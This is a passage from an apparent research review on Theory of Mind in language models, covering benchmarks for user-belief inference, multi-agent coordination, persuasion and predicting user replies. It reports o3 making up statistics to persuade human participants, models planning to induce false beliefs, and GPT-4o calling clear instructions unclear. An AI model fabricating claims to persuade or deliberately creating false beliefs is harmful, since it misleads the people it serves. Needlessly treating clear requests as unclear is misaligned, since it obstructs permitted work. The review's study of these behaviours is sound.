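| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

The prompt about beliefs raised all four scores by 5 to 13 points. Extra reasoning explains little of this, since an ordinary step-by-step prompt only got GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.0. The content of the belief also matters, since solutions generally improved when the researchers supplied the user's true belief and background, and got worse on average when they supplied those of a user from another case.

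The earlier turns helped far more than the prompt did. Some of that help may not come from modelling the user, because the turns also contain clues to the actual problem.

A bigger weakness is that every user in *BASIS* is mistaken, much as every character in *SimpleToM* is unaware. A prompt that draws attention to the user's belief therefore also hints that the belief is wrong. An agent that distrusted every request would also face no penalty.

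The same researchers had experienced programmers annotate 100 real conversations with coding agents, and 53 began with a complete and correct instruction. In the other 47, the agent recognised the problem and acted on it only nine times, followed the instruction literally 22 times, and asked a question that stayed within the user's mistaken framing 16 times. Nine out of 47 is a poor result, even though the sample included only conversations of more than eight turns, which probably contain more misunderstandings than most.

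### Requests that leave something out

A request can be correct but incomplete. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) introduces a task called Instruction Inference, in which a simulated person and an agent cooperate on a grid to reach a gem behind locked doors. In one scenario, the person walks to a red door, stops and asks, "Can you get the red key?" A yellow door also blocks the way to the gem. The agent has to infer from the person's path which gem they want, and then bring both keys.

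There are 20 scenarios, and each of 52 students tried ten of them. The models got either two solved problems, as the students did, or seven examples with written-out reasoning and some extra rules.

| Player | Inferred the goal | Chose the best actions | Got the whole plan in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024), two solved problems | 50.0% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, seven examples | 85.0% | 92.5% | 75.0% |
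| DeepSeek-R1 (2025), two solved problems | 60.0% | 73.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seven examples | 80.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B (2025), two solved problems | 5.0% | 30.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, seven examples | 30.0% | 51.3% | 30.0% |
| Students | 80.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

With the examples, GPT-4o did about as well as the students. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from understanding the person better, because the extra rules also had the models check their answers against the grid and shorten their routes. DeepSeek-R1 got better at inferring the goal, but its actions didn't improve. In a scenario that required two red keys, it fetched the nearer one and made a mistake about the floor plan rather than the person, wrongly stating that walls blocked the other key.

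Unlike *BASIS*, this test includes some clear requests. The models had to say whether each of 20 instructions was clear, and eight were. Saad and colleagues' scores imply that GPT-4o called all 20 unclear when it had only two solved examples. With seven, it still called five of the eight clear instructions unclear. An agent that behaved this way would do well on a test where every user is wrong, but it would annoy users whose instructions are clear.

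Users sometimes leave a preference out of a request because they mentioned it in an earlier session. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that models the user's goals and preferences. After each session, the second agent summarises what the user wanted and how they like to work, and updates a lasting profile. The coding agent can consult it before deciding what to do.

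They tested the pair on 500 programming tasks with vague instructions. GPT-5 played the users, following 15 profiles based on real programmers. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) solved 18.1% of the tasks alone and 59.7% with the second agent. (The paper's introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4% for what appears to be the same comparison.) On a benchmark without past sessions, the improvement was smaller, from 51.9% to 63.4%. Letting the coding agent search the raw records of past sessions was less effective than adding the second agent, and it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 18.7% to 14.4%.

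The largest gain probably has little to do with coding style, because the tests that decide whether a task is solved come from the original software issue and don't measure how well the code fits the programmer's tastes. The simulated user knows the full details of the problem, but users with some profiles answer only one question at a time and may refuse to answer if the agent asks too many. Knowing this about a user would help an agent get the details it needs, which is a useful but narrow kind of functional Theory of Mind.

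Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system for three weeks. The developers accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions outright and another 12% with changes. The study had no comparison group, and some of the suggestions, such as keeping edits small, would suit almost any programmer. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) instead trains a model to revise its own draft after anticipating the user's response.

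### Agents that depend on other agents

Agents also work in teams, where each may know something the others don't. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) puts language models in a simulated house. One agent may be unable to leave certain rooms, another may know which object matters, and each may be able to send only a few messages. A team succeeds if everything in the house ends up in the required state, and afterwards the agents answer questions about what the others know. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent knew all the private information, so failures shouldn't come from poor navigation.

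On the hard set, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. These figures use different standards, but the gap is large under either one. Per attempt, GPT-5.4 (2026) completed 3.3% of the hard tasks and answered 44.2% of the questions correctly. When success in all three attempts was required, it completed 0% of the tasks and answered 15.0% of the questions correctly.

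On the standard set, the gap remains for some models but not others. OpenAI's o3 (2025) completed 12.5% of the tasks per attempt and answered 34.2% of the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, and Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of the tasks but answered 27.5% of the questions. To create the hard set, the researchers gave a task-writing agent examples, 90% of which were tasks that models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. Favouring failed actions is likely to widen the gap between action and belief, so the hard set is poor evidence of the gap's usual size.

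*ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) uses records of real failures in multi-agent systems instead of invented tasks. Earlier researchers had labelled these failures as misalignment between agents, meaning the agents failed to track one another's roles, knowledge or intentions correctly. Ishfaq and Melo tried to turn each failure into a question about what one agent knew and what the other should have done. In one usable case, a coding agent wrote a clock time where a scheduling tool accepts only an hour from 0 to 23, and a testing agent checked the schedule without first checking that entry.

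Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 records, of which only 39 produced a usable question. They had already set aside another 258, in which the "partner" was typically a program that ran code and had no beliefs to track. (They had checked eight of these, and all eight fitted that description.) Many of the other failures involved endless loops, repeated prompts or conflicting settings. In one, the user asked for a command-line program but the framework's settings required a graphical one. Ishfaq and Melo therefore caution that many coordination failures come from a system's design or protocol. They also rejected records that didn't contain enough evidence to show what the agent should have done, so the 39 are not an estimate of how many failures come from poor Theory of Mind.

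They then trained a small model on the 39 questions, but its weights changed so little that it gave the same answers on the held-out test as the untrained model. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether such training works. In *BASIS*, a simpler intervention, prompting agents to consider one another's mental states, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 71.5 to 79.2 on HiddenBench, where each agent holds only part of the information.

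### Why a correct prediction may go unused

Weak planning accounts for some of these failures, such as DeepSeek-R1's unreachable key, but not all of them, because Rock, Paper, Scissors against a constant opponent needs almost no planning. Juneja and colleagues tried to rule out weak planning by checking that agents could complete each task when nothing was secret. But without secrets, agents don't need to plan who should tell whom what, so an agent might pass that check and still be bad at planning messages.

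Another explanation is that training rewards good answers more than good adaptation. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, which is similar to predicting an opponent's next move, but it may give the model little practice at choosing a reply that suits a particular opponent. In Riemer and colleagues' results, the chat versions of Llama-2 predicted slightly worse than the untuned versions at all three sizes and played slightly better, though the differences in play are within the margin of error. The small reasoning model showed the same pattern more strongly. Training can also improve adaptation directly. In *BASIS*, rewarding Qwen3-8B for inferring the user's belief and background and for solving the problem raised its solution scores with ten earlier turns by 8 to 11 points in each subject.

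Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix this, however. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, reasoning models do worse than older models at Decrypto, a multiplayer word-guessing game. The textbook also reports that, in one experiment, GPT-4 could state that players in the Battle of the Sexes should take turns, but didn't take turns when it played. Riemer and colleagues add that GPT-4 did adapt to a partner who alternated once a prompt made it consider its own prediction of the partner's move.

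Poorly designed tests exaggerate the problem. Mixtral's predictions looked excellent only in a format where a model can do well by continuing a pattern, and the hard tasks in the simulated house were based on earlier failures. But Llama-3 played badly even when the prompt included the opponent's move, which flaws in measuring predictions can't explain.

Training is the best-supported of the three explanations, at least for the older models in these games. Nobody appears to have published results on any of these tests for the leading models of December 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models tested, still gained 13 points from a prompt that added no facts about the user.

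## Planning actions that change what someone believes

Planning Theory of Mind means finding out what someone believes and wants in order to change their mind. This demands more than the Sally–Anne test, where the story supplies everything that bears on Sally's belief and the reader only has to predict where she will look. If you wanted Sally to look in the box instead of the basket, you would have to find out what she had seen, work out what would change her mind, and then do it.

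### Harold's lunch

*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) illustrates the difference with Harold, who buys lunch from a food truck. The truck has moved from the north lot to the south lot since he last saw it. If his friend Grace has noticed that he always goes where he last saw the truck, she can predict, without thinking about his beliefs, that he will go north.

Suppose Grace wants a man in her building to find the truck that sells lunch. It is in the south lot, but he believes it is in the north lot. He uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, but if she urges him through that door today, he will still believe the truck is to the north and turn that way. Telling him to look out of the south window will work, because he will see the truck and his belief will change.

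In a harder version, Grace has to hide the truck's location from Luke, a colleague who is listening. She can tell both men that the south lot has free T-shirts, knowing that Harold wants one and Luke doesn't. Someone who had only watched Harold would not have connected T-shirts with Lebanese food.

A planner usually wants something that wouldn't otherwise happen, so it has to search through many possible actions, simulate the effect of each and compare the results, whereas a predictor can stop once it has found the most likely outcome. Ho and colleagues add that people often skip this process and influence one another by habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may keep using it without knowing why it pleases him.

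Planning also gives an agent a reason to ask questions. Let V(a, m) be the probability that action *a* succeeds with someone in mental state *m*. An agent that acts without asking can do no better than

max over *a* of Σₘ P(m) · V(a, m)

because it must pick one action for every state the person might be in. If a question reveals the state first, the agent can pick the best action for each, and its chance of success is

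Σₘ P(m) · max over *a* of V(a, m)

which is never smaller. Say a listener is as likely to want faster AI development as slower, and one argument wins over the first kind of listener while the opposite argument wins over the second. Guessing succeeds half the time, and asking first succeeds every time.

### Three proposals

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents MindGames, a game built around this kind of choice. A persuader and a target exchange text messages about three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things. In the scenario about AI policy, these are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader wins if the target chooses the proposal the persuader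 wants.

The effects below are invented to fit one of the researchers' examples. The target likes safety, speed and trust, so it scores a rise in any of them as +1 and a fall as −1. Effects it doesn't know about score 0. Those marked "new" are unknown to the target at the start.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | After two disclosures | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
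| A | 0 | +1 (new) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (new) | +1 (new) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (new) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially chooses C, and the persuader wants it to choose A. The persuader can win by revealing that A raises speed and that C lowers safety. Revealing only one of these facts produces a tie, and the target then keeps its earlier choice. But a persuader who reveals everything loses, because the target then prefers B. Every game has this structure, with two facts to disclose, two to withhold and five that make no difference.

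Luck therefore doesn't get a persuader far. One who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of revealing neither harmful fact, and the bracketed factor is the chance, given that, of revealing both useful ones. Their product peaks at 7.5%, when *n* is six.

In the first version of the game, the target is a program with a fixed decision rule. GPT-4o is used only to classify the persuader's messages as questions or disclosures. The program accepts any fact it is told and answers questions truthfully, but it volunteers nothing and is unaffected by rhetoric. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and could win with a single message. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader sees neither. The target may like, dislike or be indifferent to each of three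 attributes, which gives 27 possibilities, and it may lack any four of nine facts, which gives 126. Together these make 3,402 combinations, though the design of the puzzles rules out many of them. The persuader can find the right one by asking two questions, one about what the target knows and one about what it likes.

### Disclosing first and asking later

In February 2026 the same team published *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, which reports three experiments with o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April 2025. The figures are the share of games the persuader won.

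| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People playing assigned roles | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People playing assigned roles | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own views | People | 37% | 54% |

o3 played about 200 games against the program in each condition. When it was shown the target's knowledge and preferences, it won three times as often as people did. Without that information, it did no better than a persuader revealing facts at random.

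In one game it lost, o3 opened by praising proposal A for raising speed and trust, and repeated this in its next two messages. It didn't ask how the target felt about speed and trust until its fourth message. The target disliked both, but o3 argued for them again in its fifth. On average, o3 asked 4.7 questions in a hidden game and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. The order of questions and disclosures matters as well as their number, since a persuader can't take back a fact. In the 2025 study, o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, disclosed 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people.

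Moore and colleagues tried several ways of getting o1-preview to ask the target questions. Under the normal rules, it won about 20% of games in which the target's mental state was hidden, and a hint to consider asking about preferences didn't help. It won 60% with an example of a perfectly played game in the prompt, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on each turn. The latter was about as many as when it could see the target's mental state. Each variant was tested on only 20 games, but a rise from 20% to 80% is too large to be explained by chance. GPT-4o and two Llama models, which don't reason at length before answering, also asked more in these variants but won no more often. They evidently couldn't use the answers, whereas o1-preview could but rarely asked under the normal rules.

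The team concluded from the 2026 results that people use a causal model of the target, while o3 relies on associations between cues and strategies, but they concede that other explanations could fit their data. o3 might be poor at planning over several steps or at tracking who knows what. It might also act as if its conversation partner is helpful, as most people in its training text are, when the program was not. The message sorter also missed 8 of 34 disclosures in a check of 74 messages from across the three experiments, so a persuader could say the right thing without the program registering it. These errors can't explain much of o3's failure, though, because o3 won 65% of the revealed games with the same sorter.

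o1-preview's 80% is hard to square with the idea that such models have no grasp of how beliefs and wants lead to choices. Once the format made it ask, it usually worked out what to disclose. Its failure in the ordinary game is still a failure of planning Theory of Mind, because finding out what the other person believes is part of the definition. But the remedy may be much simpler than giving the model a new understanding of minds. A developer could make an agent choose, before each consequential step, between asking the user something and going ahead. Nobody appears to have published results for o3 with that format.

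People's scores also need careful interpretation. Participants did no better when the target's mental state was on the screen, which the team takes as a sign that they were modelling the target in both conditions. It's at least as likely that many weren't using the displayed information. They lost 78% of the revealed games, and the researchers suspected that they had trouble fully reading and understanding the instructions. Individual results ranged from winning every game to winning none.

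### Winning over people

In the second experiment, human participants took the program's place. The researchers assigned them likes and dislikes and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched those preferences. In the hidden condition, o3's success rate rose from 6% to 51%, even though it now asked only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed condition but not in the hidden one.

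The team then worked out what the program would have chosen given the same facts. In the hidden condition, o3's messages and the human persuaders' messages would each have persuaded the program in 2% of games. The human targets were therefore persuaded mostly by something other than the careful selection of facts that the game was designed to measure.

However, people weren't simply fooled, since their final choice was almost never worse for them than the program's. It matched the program's in 61% of games, was different but equally good for them in 20%, and was better in 19%. In the example above, A really is better for the target than C. When the two look equally good, the program stays with C, but a person may move to A, perhaps to be agreeable, and loses nothing by it. People also volunteered information, for instance by asking which option would do most for the environment, so the persuader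 didn't have to ask for it.

The third experiment used the targets' own opinions, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Persuaders could try to change what people cared about as well as what they knew, and o3 won 94% of the revealed games. It made up some of its arguments. For example, it told one person that the turbines in proposal B would raise local biodiversity by more than 20% and pay towns a 2% royalty, but the game specifies only whether each proposal raises or lowers something.

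The 94% is 17 out of 18 games. The sample is this small because the team excluded every game in which the target's first choice, made before any messages, wasn't the best one by the target's own values. This removed 182 of the 366 finished games in the second experiment and 224 of 370 in the third. In the third, it removed three quarters of o3's games and about half of the human persuaders' games. Persuaders couldn't have influenced that first choice, so the exclusions don't directly favour either side, but they leave small and uneven samples.

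With the excluded games included, o3's lead over human persuaders in the third experiment also becomes significant in the hidden condition, but the gap between o3's own hidden and revealed results, 43% against 94%, is no longer significant. So there is good evidence that o3 was at least as persuasive as these human persuaders, but only weak evidence that it used what it was told about real listeners.

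The content of o3's messages probably mattered more to its success in persuading people than the number of facts they included. The researchers suggest that o3 persuades people by flooding them with information, and it did disclose about twice as many facts as human persuaders in the third experiment. But their statistical check gives this explanation little support, because the number of facts disclosed didn't significantly predict success in either experiment with human targets. In the second experiment, longer messages were associated with less success, and o3 still had a significant advantage after the researchers controlled for message length and the number of facts.

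### Changing beliefs without talking

An agent can also change what people believe by controlling what they see. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) test this in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* with NCP-ExploreToM (NCP stands for "non-conversational planning"), in which the player must produce a given list of beliefs. It adapts Sclar and colleagues' program for generating belief stories. The player can move characters in and out of rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, carry objects between rooms, and change an object's properties, such as a laptop's battery charge.

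One goal that the researchers used to explain the game to people has three parts: Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in reception. The solution is the Sally–Anne story run in reverse:

1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she can't see it.

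Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, or combine two or three simple goals that must all hold at the end. The researchers set each of the 120 goals in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks. Forty people did 15 tasks each, so one person attempted each task. The scores below are separate for the 160 tasks that require only true beliefs and the 440 that include at least one false belief.

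| Player | True beliefs only | At least one false belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| People | 89.4% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 64.4% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 76.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 69.4% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 88.1% | 0.2% |

Overall, GPT-5 completed about 82% of the tasks and people completed 64%. The human figure depends a good deal on the set-up. In a pilot, people read the tasks as text, as the models did, and scored so poorly that the researchers switched to a click-and-drag display for them. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't pass two practice tasks.

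Every player did worse when a task included a false belief, largely because those tasks are more demanding. A player can probably meet most true-belief goals by putting everything in its place while everyone watches, which takes hardly any thought about minds. To create a false belief, the player needs somebody to be out of the room at the right moment. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, matched GPT-5 on true beliefs but failed all but one of the tasks that included a false belief. Slater and colleagues are too optimistic when they call the gap a positive sign for alignment because deception seems to be the harder skill. The gap is only eight points in the strongest model, and it doesn't show whether a model would choose to deceive anyone, because the researchers assigned the goals.

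They also turned each task into a set of questions about a story in which the goal had already come about. On the tasks with false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly 84% of the time but produced the beliefs itself only 34% of the time, a familiar gap between stating a belief and acting on it. GPT-5 had no such gap, scoring 77% on the questions and 79.5% on the actions. More surprisingly, it completed 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had got wrong. This may be because an agent can choose a simple route to the goal, whereas the questions are about a story someone else chose. GPT-5's answers to the questions were a poor guide to which beliefs it could bring about.

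Slater and colleagues found that models' results varied more across settings than people's did. The evidence for this is weak for GPT-5, whose success rate on tasks with false beliefs had a standard deviation of about four percentage points across the five settings. With 88 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce that much variation.

### What the player gets to see

OpenAI's models did badly in one study and well in the other. This may be because GPT-5, which came out four months after o3, is a better model, but the games also differ in what the player has to find out.

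| | MindGames, hidden | MindGames, revealed | NCP-ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other knows | The player must ask | On the screen | Follows from events that the player controls |
| What the other wants | The player must ask | On the screen | Doesn't matter, because characters always obey |
| After a mistaken disclosure | The target can't unlearn it | The target can't unlearn it | A character can look again and update |

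In NCP-ExploreToM, everyone starts in the same room, characters act only when the player directs them, and they believe only what they have observed. The player can therefore work out every character's beliefs from its own list of moves. This makes the game much closer to the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 won 65% against the program and o1-preview won 78%. Together, the two studies suggest that the best models of 2025 could usually plan how to change a belief once they knew the other person's state of mind, and that o3's main weakness was in finding that out.

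No one has published scores for the same model on both games, so this explanation remains untested. A direct test would start NCP-ExploreToM with characters who had already seen things the player hadn't, and let the player question them. There also appear to be no results on MindGames for models newer than o3, or on NCP-ExploreToM for models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025, so we don't know how the leading models of December 2026 would do on either game.

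Real users are a mixture of the two. They volunteer a lot of information, as the human targets did, and the targets' openness is probably why o3 managed with so few questions. But users don't usually mention a false belief they have no reason to doubt. Someone who wrongly thinks the backup is working won't bring it up, so an agent that waits for the user to mention it will find out about the problem too late.

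### Does persuasion require a model of the listener?

The second and third experiments are strong evidence that a system can reliably change people's minds without knowing what they think. o3 often won with people, even though its messages would rarely have moved a target who responded only to well-chosen facts.

Larger studies of persuasion point the same way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers personalised some conversations by giving models the person's initial opinion and reasons, or by training models on such information together with details like age and party. Personalisation ought to help if models persuade by understanding their listener,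 but it added only 0.43 points on average across these methods, and no single method added more than one. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked far better, raising the average shift from 8.3 points with a basic prompt to 10.6. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing more about someone in advance, so modelling the listener may still be useful. The models in the comparison group also held a conversation, so they could respond to whatever the person said. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model did. Some of that extra effect may come from answering the doubts people raise, which would require at least a rough idea of what they think.

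A fairer test gives the persuader the wrong information about a listener. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had GPT-4.5 and human writers write short charity appeals for groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants read some appeals written for their own group, some for a very different group and some for nobody in particular. Matching the appeal to the reader helped in one of the two experiments, and mismatching it hurt in the other. Fitting the message to the reader can therefore matter, but not consistently, and knowing that someone is elderly and religious is very different from knowing what they believe about a charity. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in its review of earlier work.

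The inference fails for people as well. Human persuaders in the second experiment also won about a third of their hidden games with messages that would have moved the program only 2% of the time. This doesn't show that they lacked a Theory of Mind. Some people had shown against the program that they could plan when they had to, and here they didn't need to. Much everyday persuasion probably works like Grace's pleasing phrase, by reusing arguments that people have responded well to before. By the same reasoning, o3's success with people doesn't show that it lacks a model of the listener. The only evidence for a deficit comes from its games against the program.

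Better evidence would be a message that changes when only the listener's beliefs change. In the folder example, an agent could warn every user that deletion is permanent and they may lose their work. This would stop many people from deleting their only copy, and the agent would look perceptive. But it would also stop people who know they have another copy on a different disk. To treat the two groups differently, the agent has to ask whether there is another copy and act on the answer.

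## Predicting how a user will react to the assistant's reply

Before sending a reply, an assistant can try to predict how this particular user will react. In the notation of the folder example, that means estimating P(r | a, h), where *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is a reply the assistant is considering, and *r* is what the user says or does next, such as a correction, an approval, a new request or silence. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes a prompt of this form, in which a model receives the history and a "potential assistant response" and must predict the next message from the user or a software tool.

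Predicting a user's next message differs from role-playing a user. A developer usually tells the role-player what the user wants and accepts any plausible message, whereas a predictor has to infer what this particular user wants and predict the message they actually send. To compare generated and real messages fairly, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) holds the conversation, the other speaker and the target user fixed, then pairs the generated message with the one the user wrote at that point.

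A realistic simulator can be a poor predictor. Suppose 70% of users accept a certain kind of draft and 30% object. A simulated user that accepts at random 70% of the time reproduces this split, but it matches a given user's reaction only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A predictor that always expects acceptance is right 70% of the time, although it simulates users poorly because it never objects. To beat 70%, a predictor has to use information in the conversation that distinguishes users who will object from those who won't.

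### How well models predict real users

Leer, Trost and Voruganti (2023), in *Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error*, had GPT-4 predict each message from users of an AI tutor built on the same model. GPT-4 then compared the prediction with the real message, noted what the difference revealed about the user, and looked up these notes before later predictions. GPT-4 also rated its own predictions, marking 42.7% as "wrong" without the notes and 33.1% with them. The share it rated most accurate also fell, from 15.1% to 10.6%, so the notes seem to have made the predictions more cautious but not more precise.

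The task is still hard for newer models. *OnePred* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hid the user's last message in real chatbot conversations and had models predict it. Other models had already screened out messages that nobody could have foreseen, such as sudden changes of topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, averaged 45.3 out of 100 when it read the whole conversation and 47.9 when it instead read short running notes it had kept on what the user wanted. A score of 47.9 is about 2.9 on the underlying five-point scale, where 3 means the right topic but the wrong question. Human markers gave almost the same scores.

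When given the whole conversation, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved from 35.1 to 42.4 after training on the task, which put it within three points of Gemini.

A model might predict a user's next message better if it knew what the user was thinking. To test this, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, recruited 1,058 people to chat with AI models about tasks they chose, while privately noting why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then predicted the users' next messages, and another model scored how close each prediction came in meaning. The average score was 21.6 out of 100 when the models saw only the conversation and 30.6 when they also saw the private notes. Claude improved the most, from 21.3 to 35.5.

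The notes contain useful information, but predictions made with them were still usually far off. As with the profiles in *DialToM*, the same state of mind can lead to many different next messages.

These scores understate what an agent could do with a prediction, because an agent deciding whether to add a warning doesn't need the user's wording. It needs to know whether the user will object. Even that is harder to score than it looks. About 72% of the reactions that Jin and colleagues collected were plain approval, so a model that always predicted approval would look quite accurate. The private notes also contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, against 450 in the messages that users sent. A perfect forecast of the next message would therefore miss more than half of them. (Nor does approval prove that an answer served the user well, which is a separate problem.)

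These studies include none of the leading models of December 2026. They also can't show how the same user would have reacted to a different reply, because each real conversation contains only one reply and one reaction. Newer models won't remove this limit, which matters because an agent choosing between two drafts needs to compare how the user would react to each.

### Letting the model write the user's turn

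Developers train chatbots on conversations with markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Normally the model stops at the end of its answer. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (April 2026), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle instead added the marker that opens a user's turn and let the same model continue. They reasoned that if training had taught the model to anticipate reactions, its continuation should respond to the answer it had just given.

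The study tested 11 open-weight models. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each generated turn was a genuine follow-up, meaning one that reacted to something specific in the conversation. Its judgments matched human annotators' judgments on 90.5% of a sample.

The table shows results for part of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model family on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At 0 it always takes the most probable word, while at 1 it chooses words in proportion to its own probabilities.

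| Model | Problems solved | Follow-ups at temperature 0 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 95.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 18.0% |

Accuracy rises steadily with model size, but the number of follow-ups does not. At temperature 1, the smallest model wrote more follow-ups than either the 9B or the 122B model.

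The model families failed in different ways. Across all five benchmarks, the Qwen models usually repeated the user's question word for word. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models mostly continued as the assistant, and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 often wrote planning notes. Some follow-ups were good. For example, after writing two versions of a cover letter, GLM-4.7 continued as the user with "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further."

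Shekkizhar and colleagues consider whether these results reflect only the effect of post-training on the user's side of the conversation, rather than a lack of anticipation. If most of a model's training conversations had a single question and answer, the most likely text after a user marker is a new question. They reply that this is the gap they want to expose, because such training gave the model no examples of what follows an answer.

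I don't think that reply is enough, because the near-zero scores at temperature 0 are partly a product of the method. A model could give reactions a large share of its probability in total and still repeat the question every time, because that share is split among thousands of possible reactions, none as likely as the exact repetition. Temperature 1 is the better guide, since the model then produces reactions about as often as the probability it assigns them. By that measure, Qwen3.5-27B put roughly 22% of its probability on genuine follow-ups to mathematics answers.

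The study has no human figure for these problems, so it is unclear whether 22% is low. Someone who has just received a correct answer to a school mathematics problem may well leave or ask something else, and the judge counts a new question as a failure. In the conversations that Jin and colleagues collected, about one in six messages after the first was a completely new request.

Richer conversations produce more follow-ups. Qwen3.5-2B produced them in 2.0% of cases after expert science questions, but in 36.7% when it continued real conversations about health. Cutting off the end of an answer also raised GLM-4.7's rate on GSM8K from 1% to 55%, because the missing text left an obvious problem to point out. The same cut made no difference to Qwen3.5-27B, which kept repeating the question.

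The most telling result comes from training Qwen3.5-2B further on about 5,000 examples from longer conversations, using only the assistant's side. Its follow-up rate rose from 1–2% to 46–48% on two benchmarks, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. This training was brief and did not train the model on what users write, so it probably taught the model little about users. More likely, it weakened the model's tendency to restart the conversation.

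The probe therefore measures what a model does by default when it plays the user, which matters to anyone planning to have two copies of a model talk to each other. It is poor evidence of whether a model can predict a user's reaction when asked to, and it doesn't compare the model's predictions with real users' replies.

### Drafting, predicting and revising

*Collaborative Theory of Mind*, from October 2026, trains an assistant to predict reactions and use them. The assistant is Qwen3-8B, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, plays the user. The simulated user knows things that the assistant doesn't, such as the detailed requirements for a program. Each round goes as follows:

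1. The assistant writes a short plan and chooses to ask, draft or commit.
2. If it asks, the user sees the question and answers. The assistant makes no prediction.
3. If it drafts, it writes an answer that the user can't see yet, followed by the reply it expects, in the user's own voice.
4. A fixed set of rules classifies the expected reply as satisfied or unsatisfied. A question mark or a word such as "wrong" or "instead" counts as unsatisfied.
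5. If the expected reply is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times. The user then sees the latest draft and responds.
6. If the assistant commits, the last draft that the user saw becomes the final answer.

Training requires a correct answer for each prediction. For the draft that the user saw, this is the user's actual reply. For each discarded draft, the simulated user writes a reply after the conversation ends. Records of real conversations don't include these counterfactual replies, because users never see the discarded drafts. The replies aren't quite what a user would have said, though, because the simulated user also sees any earlier drafts and predictions from that round.

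The prediction loss is

L = −(1/|S|) Σ (1/|u|) log π(u | h, d)

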